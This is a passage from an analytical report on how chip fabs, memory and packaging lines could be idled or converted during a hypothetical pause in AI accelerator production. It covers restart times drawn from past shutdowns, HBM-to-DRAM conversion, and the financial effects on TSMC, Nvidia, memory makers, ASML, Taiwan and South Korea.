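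Keeping a very large site safe takes many more people. Financial News' *Some Production Lines Begin 'Warm-Down' Ahead of Strike* (2026) reports that Samsung estimated it would need 7,087 workers a day during the strike, 2,396 for safety and 4,691 to protect products and materials. That is about 9 percent of its chip staff. The union replied that weekend staffing would be enough, according to Kim's *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling* (2026). A long stop would probably need fewer people than Samsung estimated, since an empty line has no wafers to protect.

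Many chipmaking machines work in a vacuum, including ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools. Companies can leave them on standby, but there seems to be no public figure for how long an EUV machine can sit unused or how long it then takes to restart. Most owners would need help from ASML's engineers, and after a worldwide halt all the owners would want that help at the same time.

NXP restored heating, cooling and safety systems and tested the air for several days before staff started on the machines, just under 1,000 in each fab. Powering up the machines took many days, and showing that they were fit for production took several more. Engineers measured particles a thousandth of the width of a hair, and a single one could lead to a long search for its source. After a pause of many months, nearly every machine would also have passed its time limit for every product family, so qualification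 runs that normally come up one at a time would all be due at once.

Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, recovers last. Engineers can test single steps within days, but they learn the full effect of a correction only when a wafer reaches the end of the line, months later. Two or three rounds of correction could take most of a year. A restarted process should need fewer rounds than a new one because engineers know the settings from before the stop.

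### Three depths of stop

Leaving aside permanent dismantling, a company can idle a fab at three depths.

| Depth | What stays on | Time until the line can run normally | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced utilization | Everything, with fewer new wafers | None, but finished output lags new wafers by months | Owners cancel expansion or move idle machines elsewhere |
| Warm idle | Power, clean room, gases and vacuum | Two to three weeks after a short stop; no public evidence for a stop of years | Machines drift out of tune and staff leave |
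| Cold shutdown | Safety systems | Six weeks to six months in known cases; no public evidence for a stop of years | Machines deteriorate without vacuum and clean air |

Memory makers used the mildest form of idling when demand collapsed in 2022. Kioxia, a Japanese maker of flash memory, cut its wafer starts by about 30 percent from that October. Micron announced a cut of about 20 percent in November and deepened it to nearly 30 percent during 2023. Samsung waited until April 2023 to cut production. The lines kept running, so the companies could raise output again as orders returned. However, Micron moved some of its idle equipment to newer processes that need more machines per wafer, which reduced its wafer capacity. These cuts are the best available evidence on how deliberately reducing output affects later supply. Most of the lasting effect came from the accompanying cut in investment in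 new fabs.

The clearest figures for a warm idle come from NXP, where a planned maintenance stop at one fab takes about a week and the restart takes two more. An analyst at KB Securities gave a similar figure for Samsung of two to three weeks to restart and stabilize the lines after an 18-day strike. South Korea's prime minister was much more pessimistic. Malay Mail (2026) quotes him as saying that a temporary pause on chip lines leads to months of inactivity, and Asia Economy reports his claim that even a brief halt would force Samsung to discard everything in process. He was trying to prevent a strike, and the record of short, orderly stops does not support his claims, though a restart may well take months after a two-year stop.

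In a cold shutdown, the owner cuts the power. The machines can then no longer hold their vacuum or stay clean, so they deteriorate, and Asia Economy describes the recovery as slow and expensive. The same article reports that Samsung shut down some equipment this way on its contract manufacturing lines at Pyeongtaek in 2024, because orders were so weak that saving electricity seemed worth the difficult recovery.

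Samsung's partial shutdown of its Pyeongtaek lines is probably the closest public precedent for a deliberate halt in advanced chip production. By November 2024 Samsung had shut more than 30 percent of the lines, which make 4-, 5- and 7-nanometer chips, and it planned to shut about half by the end of the year. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly to Ramp up Foundry Production* (2025) relays a Korean report that Samsung had lifted the shutdown by February 2025 and aimed for full capacity from June. In August, TrendForce's *Samsung Sees Mature Node Uptick on 4–8nm Demand Since June* (2025) reported that utilization had climbed from below 50 percent to its highest level.

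The recovery took about six months after a stop of several months. Samsung spent part of that time finding customers, so the technical restart may have been much faster. But it is unclear how many machines went fully cold, or whether any were EUV tools. Samsung also had working lines on the same site, with trained staff and spare parts close by. It would not have that help during a worldwide halt.

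### Storm, contamination and earthquakes

Samsung's fab in Austin lost power and water in the same storm as NXP's. The company said the outage affected about 71,000 wafers and caused 300 to 400 billion won in damage, or up to $360 million (Kim, 2021, *W400 bil. losses incurred from Austin fab shutdown*). By March 31, about six weeks after the storm, production had recovered to 90 percent. The shutdown lasted four weeks, and a Samsung executive said that advance notice of the outage had given staff time to prepare and helped them recover sooner than they expected (ChannelNews, *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million*).

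NXP had only a few hours' warning before it stopped production on February 15. It could not bring most staff back until February 27 and was still checking safety in mid-March. Much of the delay came from damage to the building. Pipes had burst in the cold, and workers had to cut holes in the roof to lift out damaged air-handling equipment by crane. A planned stop would avoid nearly all of this damage.

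In late January 2022, a contaminated material disrupted flash memory production at the Yokkaichi and Kitakami plants in Japan, which Kioxia shares with Western Digital, although the buildings and machines were sound. Armstrong reports that the plants had to close for two weeks. Operations returned to normal in late February, but Western Digital (2022) expected the shortfall to spread over two quarters as the plants returned to full output.

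Western Digital reported losing about 7 exabytes of storage capacity to chemical contamination. Blocks and Files' *Chemical contamination at Kioxia, Western Digital NAND fabs cleaned up* puts this at 29 percent of a quarter's output. The company expected charges of $250 to $270 million, including some unrelated items.

TSMC recovered much faster from two earthquakes. After the one in April 2024, more than 70 percent of its machines were working again within ten hours, and all of them were by the end of the third day, according to a company statement that TrendForce reproduces. The power had stayed on and the EUV machines were unharmed. TSMC scrapped some wafers and lost about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million) after insurance.

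The January 2025 earthquake cost more. TSMC (2025) put the loss at NT$5.3 billion, about $160 million, but did not say how many wafers were lost. *TSMC reports up to 20,000 wafers may be scrapped due to earthquake* (SemiMedia, 2025) takes its figure from unnamed reports. Production returned to normal within a few days, and TSMC kept its forecast for the year.

In these cases, recovery time depended heavily on whether the building kept its power and clean air. TSMC kept both and recovered in days, while the Austin fabs lost both and needed more than a month. Accidents also destroy wafers and equipment that a planned stop would protect, so a planned pause would probably cause smaller losses.

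The recovery times, on the other hand, probably understate how long a restart would take after a two-year pause. After a storm or an earthquake, the staff are waiting to come back, suppliers are still delivering, and customers want every wafer. Toolmakers can send engineers from elsewhere because the rest of the industry is working. Two years is also long enough for seals and chemicals to age, for people to take other jobs and for customers to move to newer designs, which three days or six weeks is not. There seems to be no public case of a company leaving an advanced fab idle for two years and then restarting it, so any figure for that restart is a guess.

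### HBM and packaging lines

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) wafers are made in ordinary memory fabs, with the same time limits and restart problems as other memory wafers. A halt aimed only at HBM would need to stop only the later steps, in which manufacturers thin the dies, stack them and connect the layers. No memory maker appears to have published a restart time for those steps.

Each stack of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, sits on a logic die. Samsung makes that die on the same advanced lines that it shut down in 2024. If those lines stood idle, Samsung could not complete its HBM4 even with its memory fabs running. Other suppliers have their own sources for the die, so restarting HBM production would depend on several supply chains at once.

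Advanced packaging has far fewer steps than wafer production. In Epoch AI's model, a logic die spends one to four weeks in testing and cutting and then about eight weeks in packaging, final assembly and testing. A packaging line could therefore empty in about two months. After a restart, it could deliver its first new accelerators in about the same time if finished dies and HBM were in stock.

Finished dies should keep much better than half-processed wafers, so a government could stop packaging but let the fabs complete their wafers. This would leave a stockpile of parts instead of accelerators. However, much of the work in progress would already have entered packaging. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of work in progress in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that about 70 percent of it was already in packaging, with the HBM committed.

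Mistakes after a restart would cost more in packaging than in wafer fabrication, because a bad wafer step ruins a wafer, while a failed packaging attempt can scrap a good logic die and several good stacks of HBM. Companies would probably restart packaging slowly, then, perhaps with older or cheaper parts first. There is no public record of a long stop at a CoWoS line.

### Skilled staff and small suppliers

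Fabs are highly automated but still depend on their staff from hour to hour. During a one-day walkout at Samsung in April 2026, output on the contract manufacturing lines reportedly fell 58 percent in the affected shift and memory output fell 18 percent (Fortune, 2026). After a long stop, the engineers who know why a particular machine malfunctions may no longer work at the fab.

*Over 80% Of Samsung Foundry Workers Are Planning To Leave* (Saleem, 2026) reports a union-led survey of Samsung's struggling contract manufacturing division, in which 81.5 percent of respondents said they intended to leave. They complained mainly about pay, which had fallen far behind the memory division's. Unhappy workers are more likely to answer such a survey, and many people who plan to leave never do. But the division still had work to do, and a company with nothing to produce would find it harder to keep its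 best people unless somebody paid them to stay.

The evidence from the 2024 shutdown is more reassuring. Clarke, in *Reports*, cites press accounts that Samsung was cutting 30 percent of its contract manufacturing staff while it closed the lines. If Samsung made cuts that large, they did not prevent the lines from running at their highest utilization the following August.

The scope of a halt would strongly affect how much expertise the industry keeps. If governments stopped production of accelerators but allowed phone and car chips, most engineers could keep working on the same kinds of machine, often in the same building. If governments closed the advanced fabs entirely, the engineers would move to other industries, and training replacements could take longer than repairing the machines.

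Governments would find suppliers the hardest part of the chain to track. South Korea's industry minister said a halt at Samsung would hurt more than 1,700 partner companies. A large company such as ASML could survive two years of weak sales, but a small firm that cleans vacuum parts or purifies one chemical for a few customers might not. The Kioxia contamination, in which one bad material stopped two plants, shows why losing such a firm matters. A fab that lost a supplier would have to find another and test its product before using it on wafers, and it might not discover the loss until after it had restarted.

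Losing customers is a smaller worry in a worldwide halt, because chip buyers would have nowhere else to go. But if one country stopped alone, its fabs' customers could finish moving to a competitor abroad before the fabs restarted. Song Heon-jae, an economist at the University of Seoul, argues in *Samsung strike could shake trust in chip supply chain, economist warns* that buyers who leave are hard to win back, because checking a new manufacturer's process takes so much time and money.

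### How long new supply would take to return

If the factories finished their work in progress, stood in warm idle for the rest of a two-year pause and then needed only three weeks to requalify their machines, the first new supply would arrive six to eight months after the restart began. Processing new wafers would take three to five months, and turning the finished dies into accelerators ready for sale would take another ten weeks. If the restart itself took six months, as at Pyeongtaek, new supply would arrive after about a year.

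The first wafers through an empty fab could finish sooner than usual because they would meet almost no queues, and at a plant like Bosch's, wafers spend most of their time waiting. Using parked wafers or stored dies would save more time. But early yields would probably be poor, and the slowest of the logic, memory and packaging lines would hold up the rest.

Growth in the stock of chips after the pause would depend heavily on how soon factories resumed deliveries. The stock would be 1.4 times its original size when the pause ended. At the pre-pause rate of output, factories that resumed deliveries at once would add about 0.9 times the original stock in the first year, bringing the total to 2.3 times. With an eight-month delay they would add 0.3 times, for a total of 1.7, and with a year's delay the total would still be 1.4.

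The jump in usable compute on the day the pause ended would be the same in all three cases, though. After a 90 percent cut, it would be 14-fold whether the factories needed a week or a year to recover.

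## Converting the factories to other chips

A factory that switches to other products during a pause keeps its machines, staff and suppliers at work but adds few accelerators to the world's stock. It also avoids most of the restart problems of an idle factory. Logic lines can make many other products, memory lines have one very large alternative, and advanced packaging lines have almost none.

### Logic lines

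A logic fab can make any chip whose design suits its manufacturing process. Phone processors and accelerators go through the same machines and differ mainly in their masks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which already make both, could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month by the second quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026).

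Switching a factory to other chips takes a few months if another customer has a finished design for the same process. That customer orders more wafers, TSMC starts them as capacity becomes available, and the first ones leave the fab three to five months later. A new design usually takes years, so in the first year or two the converted factories would make more of the existing phone, PC and server processors.

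Demand for other chips would probably be too low to use all the converted capacity. If accelerators make up half of TSMC's high-performance computing revenue, phone chip sales would have to grow about 2.6-fold to replace the accelerator revenue.

The phone market has been shrinking because memory has become expensive. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expected phone sales to fall to about 800 million in 2026, down from 1.4 billion a year (Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*). In November, TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* put the drop in phone and PC shipments at about 20 percent. Converting memory lines would make memory cheaper and revive some of these sales, which would create part of the demand needed for chips from the converted logic lines.

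Switching a fab back to AI chips takes about as long as switching it to other chips. Once designers order accelerators again, the fab can start the wafers, and finished accelerators go on sale five to seven months later. Commitments to phone and PC customers could add to the delay.

Conversion between logic and memory is much harder. Patel says nobody can quickly turn a logic fab into a DRAM fab, or the reverse, because the two need different tools. *AI: TSMC, the ‘Fed of AI’, Eyes Memory* (Parekh, 2026) discusses a report that TSMC is considering making a new type of memory for Nvidia, in new fabs or a converted plant. Volume production could take years, even though TSMC made ordinary memory until 2008. Even conversions within the memory industry can be partial. DIGITIMES (2026) reports that Samsung is converting a line in Hwaseong to handle only the last steps of DRAM wafer processing.

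### Memory lines

HBM is a premium form of DRAM, the working memory in phones, PCs and servers. The same production lines make HBM and ordinary DRAM, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*. According to TrendForce, Samsung's newest DRAM process serves both HBM4 and ordinary server memory. HBM dies are larger, with vertical connections through the silicon that let manufacturers stack them. To convert a line, a memory maker starts wafers of an ordinary design it already sells and skips the vertical connections and the stacking. HBM wafers already in the line can't become ordinary memory, so the fab's output would change over several months.

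Memory makers already shift capacity this way when prices favor it. *Samsung Considers Shifting Some HBM3 Production To General-Purpose DRAM* (Chee, December 2025) describes a plan to shift 30 to 40 percent of Samsung's capacity for two older HBM generations to general-purpose DRAM. *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules for higher profits* (Han and Kuo) reports that the company moved capacity to DDR5, the standard memory in current servers and PCs, and freed about 80,000 DRAM wafers a month.

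Ordinary memory has nearly caught up with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in price. HBM3E used to cost four to five times as much as server DDR5, and TrendForce (2025) expected that to fall to one to two times as much by the end of 2026. HBM also yields fewer bits per wafer, so since the first quarter of 2026 a wafer of HBM has brought in less revenue and profit than a wafer of DDR5 for large server modules, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). The firm expects suppliers to divide their wafers between the two according to the HBM prices they can negotiate.

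In July, Samsung and SK Hynix were reportedly using flexible capacity for DDR5 while still delivering the HBM they had promised (DIGITIMES's *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*). Memory makers evidently consider the choice reversible, though none seems to have published how long a switch takes in either direction.

### What conversion would do to the memory shortage

Estimates of how much more wafer area HBM needs per bit range from three times, in TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close* (2026), to four times, in TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025). TrendForce's later figures for the three big suppliers allow a direct calculation. If HBM takes a share w of all DRAM wafers and supplies a share b of all DRAM bits, a bit of HBM uses

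(w / b) ÷ ((1 − w) / (1 − b))

times as many wafers as a bit of ordinary DRAM. Returning every HBM wafer to ordinary DRAM would raise the output of ordinary DRAM by w / (1 − w).

| End of year | HBM's share of DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Wafers per bit, relative to ordinary DRAM | Extra ordinary DRAM after full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 | 22% |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 | 28% |
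| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 | 43% |

DRAM capacity grows by 10 to 15 percent a year, according to TrendForce's *AI Reportedly to Consume 20% of Global DRAM Wafer Capacity in 2026* (2025), so the 28 percent gain from converting at the end of 2026 would equal roughly two years of normal growth. A later conversion would free more capacity, because HBM's share is rising. These figures assume that a converted line processes as many wafers as before, with ordinary yields.

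The 28 percent gain from conversion is large compared with the memory shortage. According to Parekh, the chairman of SK Group, SK Hynix's parent, has spoken of memory shortages of more than 20 percent through 2030. If supply is 20 percent below demand, it has to rise by 25 percent to close the gap. Conversion would add slightly more than that, if the shortage of ordinary memory is proportionally the same as that of memory overall.

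The effect on prices is harder to estimate. TechRadar reports that a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 by September 2026. If buyers take 0.5 percent more memory for every 1 percent fall in price, the extra supply would lower the price by about 39 percent, to $29. If they take only 0.25 percent more, the price would fall by 63 percent, to $18. The larger drop is more plausible because buyers seem to respond weakly to price: phone and PC shipments fell only about 20 percent while the chip's price rose more than fivefold. Either price would still be at least double the October 2025 price.

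Without conversion, DRAM prices should keep rising for a while. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, add up to an increase of 8 to 31 percent over the year.

These estimates leave out the effect of a pause on demand. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that memory and flash storage make up 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68 percent in 2027. In a near-total shutdown, those companies would cancel many of their orders just as the converted lines added supply. The shortage could quickly become a glut like the one that caused memory makers' large losses in 2023, leaving some converted lines with nothing profitable to make. Conversion would work better under a rule that stopped accelerator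 production but let existing accelerators run, because AI companies would then keep buying ordinary memory for their servers.

### Advanced packaging lines

Most CoWoS capacity would probably stand idle during a pause. Phone processors don't need the very dense wiring that CoWoS provides, and TSMC packages them in cheaper ways. Programmable chips, some network chips and supercomputer processors could use the CoWoS lines. Xilinx, a maker of programmable chips, was selling a CoWoS product by 2013, before the AI boom. But companies sell far fewer of these chips than accelerators, and there seems to be no public estimate of how much CoWoS capacity they could fill.

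TSMC could also use the floor space and some of the tools for other kinds of packaging. That would be slower to reverse, because getting replacement tools would probably take longer than restarting an intact line. A government could therefore speed up the recovery by keeping the packaging lines intact and idle, or slow it by having the tools moved or dismantled.

### Nvidia's H20 and H200

Export controls on China have twice led Nvidia to stop making an accelerator and free up the production capacity. The first was the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export limits. It has about 15 percent of the H100's processing power but more memory bandwidth, so it suits inference better than training.

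The US license requirement of April 2025 amounted to a ban on H20 sales to China (Tam and Tam (2025), in *Nvidia CEO visits Beijing after U.S. bars chip sales to China*). Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for excess inventory and purchases it had already committed to. Dunya News, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia also voided customers' orders and canceled the capacity it had booked at TSMC. TSMC had moved the production lines to other customers' chips by July, so the conversion took three months at most.

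Switching production back to the H20 looked slower than switching away from it. In July the US government promised export licenses and Nvidia announced that it would resume sales, but Huang said making new H20s from scratch could take nine months. That is a few months longer than an accelerator normally takes, perhaps because Nvidia would have had to wait for capacity on production lines that other customers were now using.

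Nvidia's stock of finished chips made a restart less urgent. On July 21, TrendForce cited supply-chain sources who saw no new orders and thought the existing stock would cover demand for the time being. Eight days later, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more chips, on top of its unsold stock. Huang was unsure how much of the written-off inventory Nvidia could still sell, saying "it's probably not 100%, but it's not 0% either" (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Won’t Restart China H20 AI Chip Production, Says Report*). The company sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China that quarter, but large Chinese orders never came.

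The H200 followed a similar course in 2026. Nvidia had made about 250,000 of the chips when it moved its H200 capacity to Vera Rubin in March, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts H200 Production on China Uncertainty* (2026). The Reuters report that Epoch AI used put the figure at 700,000, and it is unclear which is right. Nvidia could reportedly shift capacity back within about three months and supply customers from stock in the meantime. Less than two weeks later, Huang said the company had orders from licensed Chinese customers and was restarting production (Axios' *Nvidia restarting production for H200 chips for sales in China* (2026)).

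This time the main obstacle was the Chinese government. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage there because China had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter, about 2 percent of its data center revenue, and then stopped shipping them. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about 4 percent of the world's stock in January 2026.

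Both cases suggest that a logic line can change products within months. They are much weaker evidence that other products could replace accelerators during a worldwide pause. TSMC reassigned the capacity during a boom, and it gave the H200's share to another accelerator, which a pause would forbid. Both switches also came too late to prevent a stockpile, because each time Nvidia had already made hundreds of thousands of chips for a market that then closed.

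### Other chips that can run AI

A government that allowed conversion would have to decide which products count as AI chips. Gaming GPUs are the hardest to classify. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes a second, over half that of an H100. It lacks the fast links that join thousands of accelerators for a large training run, but it can run small models and experiments well.

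The RTX 5090 uses GDDR7, a fast graphics memory that needs no stacking. AI chips are now the main source of growth in demand for GDDR7, according to TrendForce's research in Su (2026), *記憶體漲價潮再起* ("memory prices rise again"). A memory maker that moved from HBM to GDDR7 might therefore still be supplying the AI industry.

Regulators could limit each chip's performance, but designers would build chips just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Regulators would also have to count the combined processing power of many smaller chips. If a permitted card had a fifth of an H100's processing power, five million of them would have as much in total as a million H100s, although they would be less useful for large training runs.

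Designers could also attach ordinary DRAM to an accelerator, which would give them more memory from each wafer but far less speed. In Patel's comparison, a stack of HBM4 delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second, while DDR5 occupying the same length of chip edge delivers 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, or 20 to 40 times less. The processor would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel doubts that paying customers want slow models, but a developer with no other choice during a pause might accept them.

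Server processors add little AI computing power, but AI systems increasingly need more of them per GPU. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a shift from about one processor for every four GPUs towards one for each. If factories made server processors and DDR5 during a pause, stored accelerators could go into service sooner.

A converted line could also switch back in secret. Inspectors can't easily tell from a fab's machines whether its wafers will become phone chips or accelerators, so they would need to check the masks, the orders and samples of the finished dies. In a memory fab, the vertical connections and the stacking machines would reveal HBM production. Inspectors could seal the stacking machines and the CoWoS packaging lines and let the wafer fabs run. Someone could still store logic dies for later packaging, so inspectors would also have to count dies.

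The same flexibility would help after the pause, because converted factories could deliver new accelerators five to seven months after the restart. If they produced at the pre-pause rate, a stock that was 1.4 times its original size at the restart would reach 1.8 to 1.9 times that size a year later, compared with 1.4 to 1.7 times if the factories had been idled.

### Chips restricted by design

Chipmakers could also keep making AI chips that have only limited uses. The most restrictive kind has one model's weights, the numbers that training produces, built into its circuits. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, presented such a chip in February 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and can't load a different model.

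A chip built to run one fixed model would add very little to the hardware overhang, because nobody could use it to train a new model or to run a better one when the pause ended. It would still serve customers and give logic fabs something to make. Its greatest commercial weakness is that models go out of date within months, but a pause would slow the arrival of new models, so the chip would keep its value for longer. Regulators could approve the model and the chip design before production began.

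The restriction is only partial. Taalas lets customers load small adapters, sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behavior, so a regulator would have to decide whether to allow them. A fixed model could also help with AI research, for instance by writing code or producing training data for a later system, and a more capable model would be more useful for this. If a government discovered a dangerous flaw in the built-in model, it could not fix the flaw by changing the weights and would have to recall the chips or switch them off.

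Model size is another obstacle. At 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips. Denser designs should reduce that number, but the first permitted products would probably be small models. The Taalas chip also uses no HBM, so making it would provide no work for HBM stackers or CoWoS lines.

A looser design would let users change the weights but limit the links between chips, so that a few could run a model together but thousands could not train one efficiently. These chips could run any model small enough to fit, including models released after the pause. They would be easier to sell, but each one would add to the computing power available at the restart.

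## What a halt would cost the supply chain

Most of a chip factory's costs are fixed, so they continue when production stops. These include most salaries, the upkeep of the clean room and, above all, the machines. The variable costs, which rise and fall with output, include blank wafers, chemicals and part of the electricity.

A chip company usually pays for its machines before they produce anything. Its accountants spread the price over the years it expects to use them, and each year's share, called depreciation, counts as a cost whether or not the machines run. TSMC's depreciation, including a similar but much smaller charge for assets such as licenses, came to about NT$198.5 billion ($6.2 billion) in the second quarter of 2026. That equals 48 percent of the quarter's production costs, although some of the depreciation belongs to research. The quarterly figure is the first-half total in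 TSMC's *Consolidated Financial Statements for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) minus the NT$165.5 billion that TSMC (2026) reported for the first quarter.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs. It falls when factories run below capacity, because the same fixed costs are spread over fewer chips.

### A quarter at TSMC without high-performance computing

TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was NT$1,494 billion, or $46.7 billion, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). Zhang's record of the earnings call gives a gross margin of 66.4 percent, and research and other operating expenses of 7.8 percent of revenue. Operating profit was about NT$877 billion.

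High-performance computing brought in 68 percent of the revenue. The category also includes processors for PCs and servers, so a ban on accelerators alone would remove only part of it. The table below shows TSMC's operating profit if it lost all of this revenue or half of it, on these assumptions:

- The revenue disappears for the whole quarter, and other sales do not change.
- Depreciation is the same as in the second quarter and belongs entirely to production costs.
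- High-performance chips account for the same share of production costs as of revenue.
- Operating expenses do not change.
- TSMC collects no cancellation fees and writes off no inventory.

| Share of other production costs that stops with output | Profit if all the revenue is lost (NT$ billion) | Profit if half is lost (NT$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66 | 471 |
| Half | −37 | 419 |
| None | −141 | 368 |

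The middle row seems the most realistic, because an idle line still needs staff, maintenance and clean air. In that row, losing 68 percent of revenue eliminates operating profit. If only half the category disappears, operating profit falls by 52 percent, but TSMC's operating margin stays above 40 percent. These figures may be slightly optimistic, since depreciation was probably higher in the third quarter than in the second.

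TSMC could report a loss without using up its cash, because depreciation is not a cash expense. With depreciation added back, even the worst case in the table leaves about NT$58 billion a quarter before taxes, interest and new investment. The company also held NT$4 trillion ($126 billion) in cash and securities at the end of September. It could afford to leave its accelerator lines idle for two years, but would have trouble also paying for new ones. It spent NT$443 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter alone.

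### Memory makers, Nvidia and ASML

Converting HBM lines could cost SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron more than leaving the lines idle. HBM uses about 22 percent of DRAM wafers and now earns less per wafer than server memory. If the three companies stopped making HBM and demand for ordinary memory did not fall, they would lose roughly a fifth of their DRAM revenue.

If they converted the lines instead, they would have more memory to sell, but the price drop of 39 to 63 percent estimated earlier would apply to all of it. Their total DRAM revenue would therefore fall by about the same percentage. Phone and PC makers would gain much of what the memory makers lost.

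A memory maker deciding alone would face a closer choice. Suppose it has a third of the market and its two rivals leave their HBM lines idle. Converting its own lines would raise its revenue from ordinary memory by about 7 percent if buyers respond to lower prices as strongly as assumed in the 39 percent estimate, but reduce it by about 11 percent if they respond as weakly as assumed in the 63 percent estimate. Memory makers might therefore prefer to keep some lines idle even if a government allowed conversion.

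Nvidia's costs are structured very differently because it owns no fabs. Its data center business brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue last quarter. At the company's average gross margin, losing that business would remove about $80 billion of gross profit a quarter and leave about $6 billion to pay for research and everything else. Nvidia would in principle save the cost of the chips it no longer sold. But it has $390 billion of supply commitments, equal to about four and a half quarters of its current gross profit, so it would still owe much of that cost for as long as suppliers insisted on payment.

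ASML sells lithography machines to chipmakers that are expanding or upgrading, so its orders can fall much faster than chip production. For example, a chipmaker might expand its stock of machines by 8 percent a year and replace another 4 percent. If it stops expanding, its tool orders fall by two thirds, even though its fabs are still full. If a pause then empties some of those fabs, it can use the idle machines as replacements and may order nothing.

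ASML buys many of its parts from suppliers, so it could pass some of the loss on to them. It would also keep some income from servicing machines already in use. Its spending on engineers and research would be harder to cut, since chipmakers would need the same people at the restart.

### Canceled tools and unfinished fabs

TSMC's capital budget shows how much business its suppliers could lose. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Wendell Huang said that 70 to 80 percent of the year's $60 to $64 billion budget would go to advanced processes, or about $42 to $51 billion. TSMC had spent about $41 billion of the total by the end of September, leaving $19 to $23 billion planned for the last three months of the year.

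Toolmakers are probably preparing for even larger orders. Zhang cites an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for 2027, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. A toolmaker has to hire staff and order components well before it delivers a machine, so a sudden pause would leave it with more of both than it needed.

In July, TSMC added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. When an analyst asked for a timetable, chief executive C.C. Wei said it would depend on the market. TSMC can therefore slow this spending, and a long pause would give it strong reason to do so.

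Some suppliers would also be waiting for payment when the pause began. At the end of June, TSMC owed contractors and equipment suppliers NT$290.9 billion (about $9.1 billion), 64 percent more than six months earlier. TSMC could easily pay these bills. A smaller chipmaker might delay payment, and the specialized firms whose closure could later hold up a restart would be the least able to wait.

Opening a finished fab during a pause would add costs without much revenue. New production lines lower profit margins even in a boom. TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter because it shipped more 2-nanometer chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026), and the company expected the new process to take 3 to 4 percentage points off the margin in the second half of the year. During a pause, TSMC would probably finish the buildings and leave them empty,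 or stop before installing the machines.

The later a pause begins, the higher the fixed costs will be. TSMC's 2026 capital budget is about two and a half times its annualized second-quarter depreciation. Most of that spending has not yet been recorded as depreciation, which starts when a machine is ready for use. MarketBeat's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) summarizes management's January forecast that depreciation would rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, and TSMC has raised its capital budget since then.

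Cuts to research would take the longest to notice. TSMC spent NT$73 billion on research and development in the second quarter. Wei says that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high-volume production now takes five to seven years. A two-year cut could therefore delay chips due well after the pause ends.

After a compute pause, suppliers would struggle to tell real orders from duplicates, as they did during the pandemic, just when they had to decide which halted projects to resume. CNAS recounts how carmakers canceled chip orders early in 2020, then found that chipmakers had given their capacity to other customers. The shortage cost the car industry an estimated $210 billion in 2021. Buyers started ordering the same chips twice to be sure of getting enough, and chipmakers expanded to meet the inflated demand.

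### Taiwan and South Korea

Chips and the AI servers built around them make up most of Taiwan's exports. TSMC, the largest exporter, should have revenue of about $176 billion in 2026 if its fourth quarter matches the forecast, and most of its customers are foreign. At the third-quarter rate, high-performance computing brings TSMC $127 billion a year. Losing half of that would cost the company about $64 billion a year, not counting any lost server sales.

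The loss would also reduce the government's tax revenue. TSMC's income tax expense for the first half of 2026 was NT$270.6 billion, or about $8.5 billion, although it owes some of that abroad. If its profit halved, its tax would fall by about half, when the government might want to support smaller suppliers.

Semiconductors made up about a quarter of South Korea's exports in 2025, before most of this year's rise in memory prices. Because those chips are mainly memory, the country's export earnings depend heavily on memory prices. A conversion that kept every Korean memory line busy could still cut those earnings sharply, as the estimates above show. Taiwan would suffer more from lost volume, because few other products need as many advanced logic wafers as accelerators do.

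A halt would also put jobs at risk. Samsung's chip division employs nearly 80,000 people, judging by the company's staffing plan for the strike. A conversion would protect most of these jobs at least for a while, even if the companies earned less.

### Could other chips pay for new factories?

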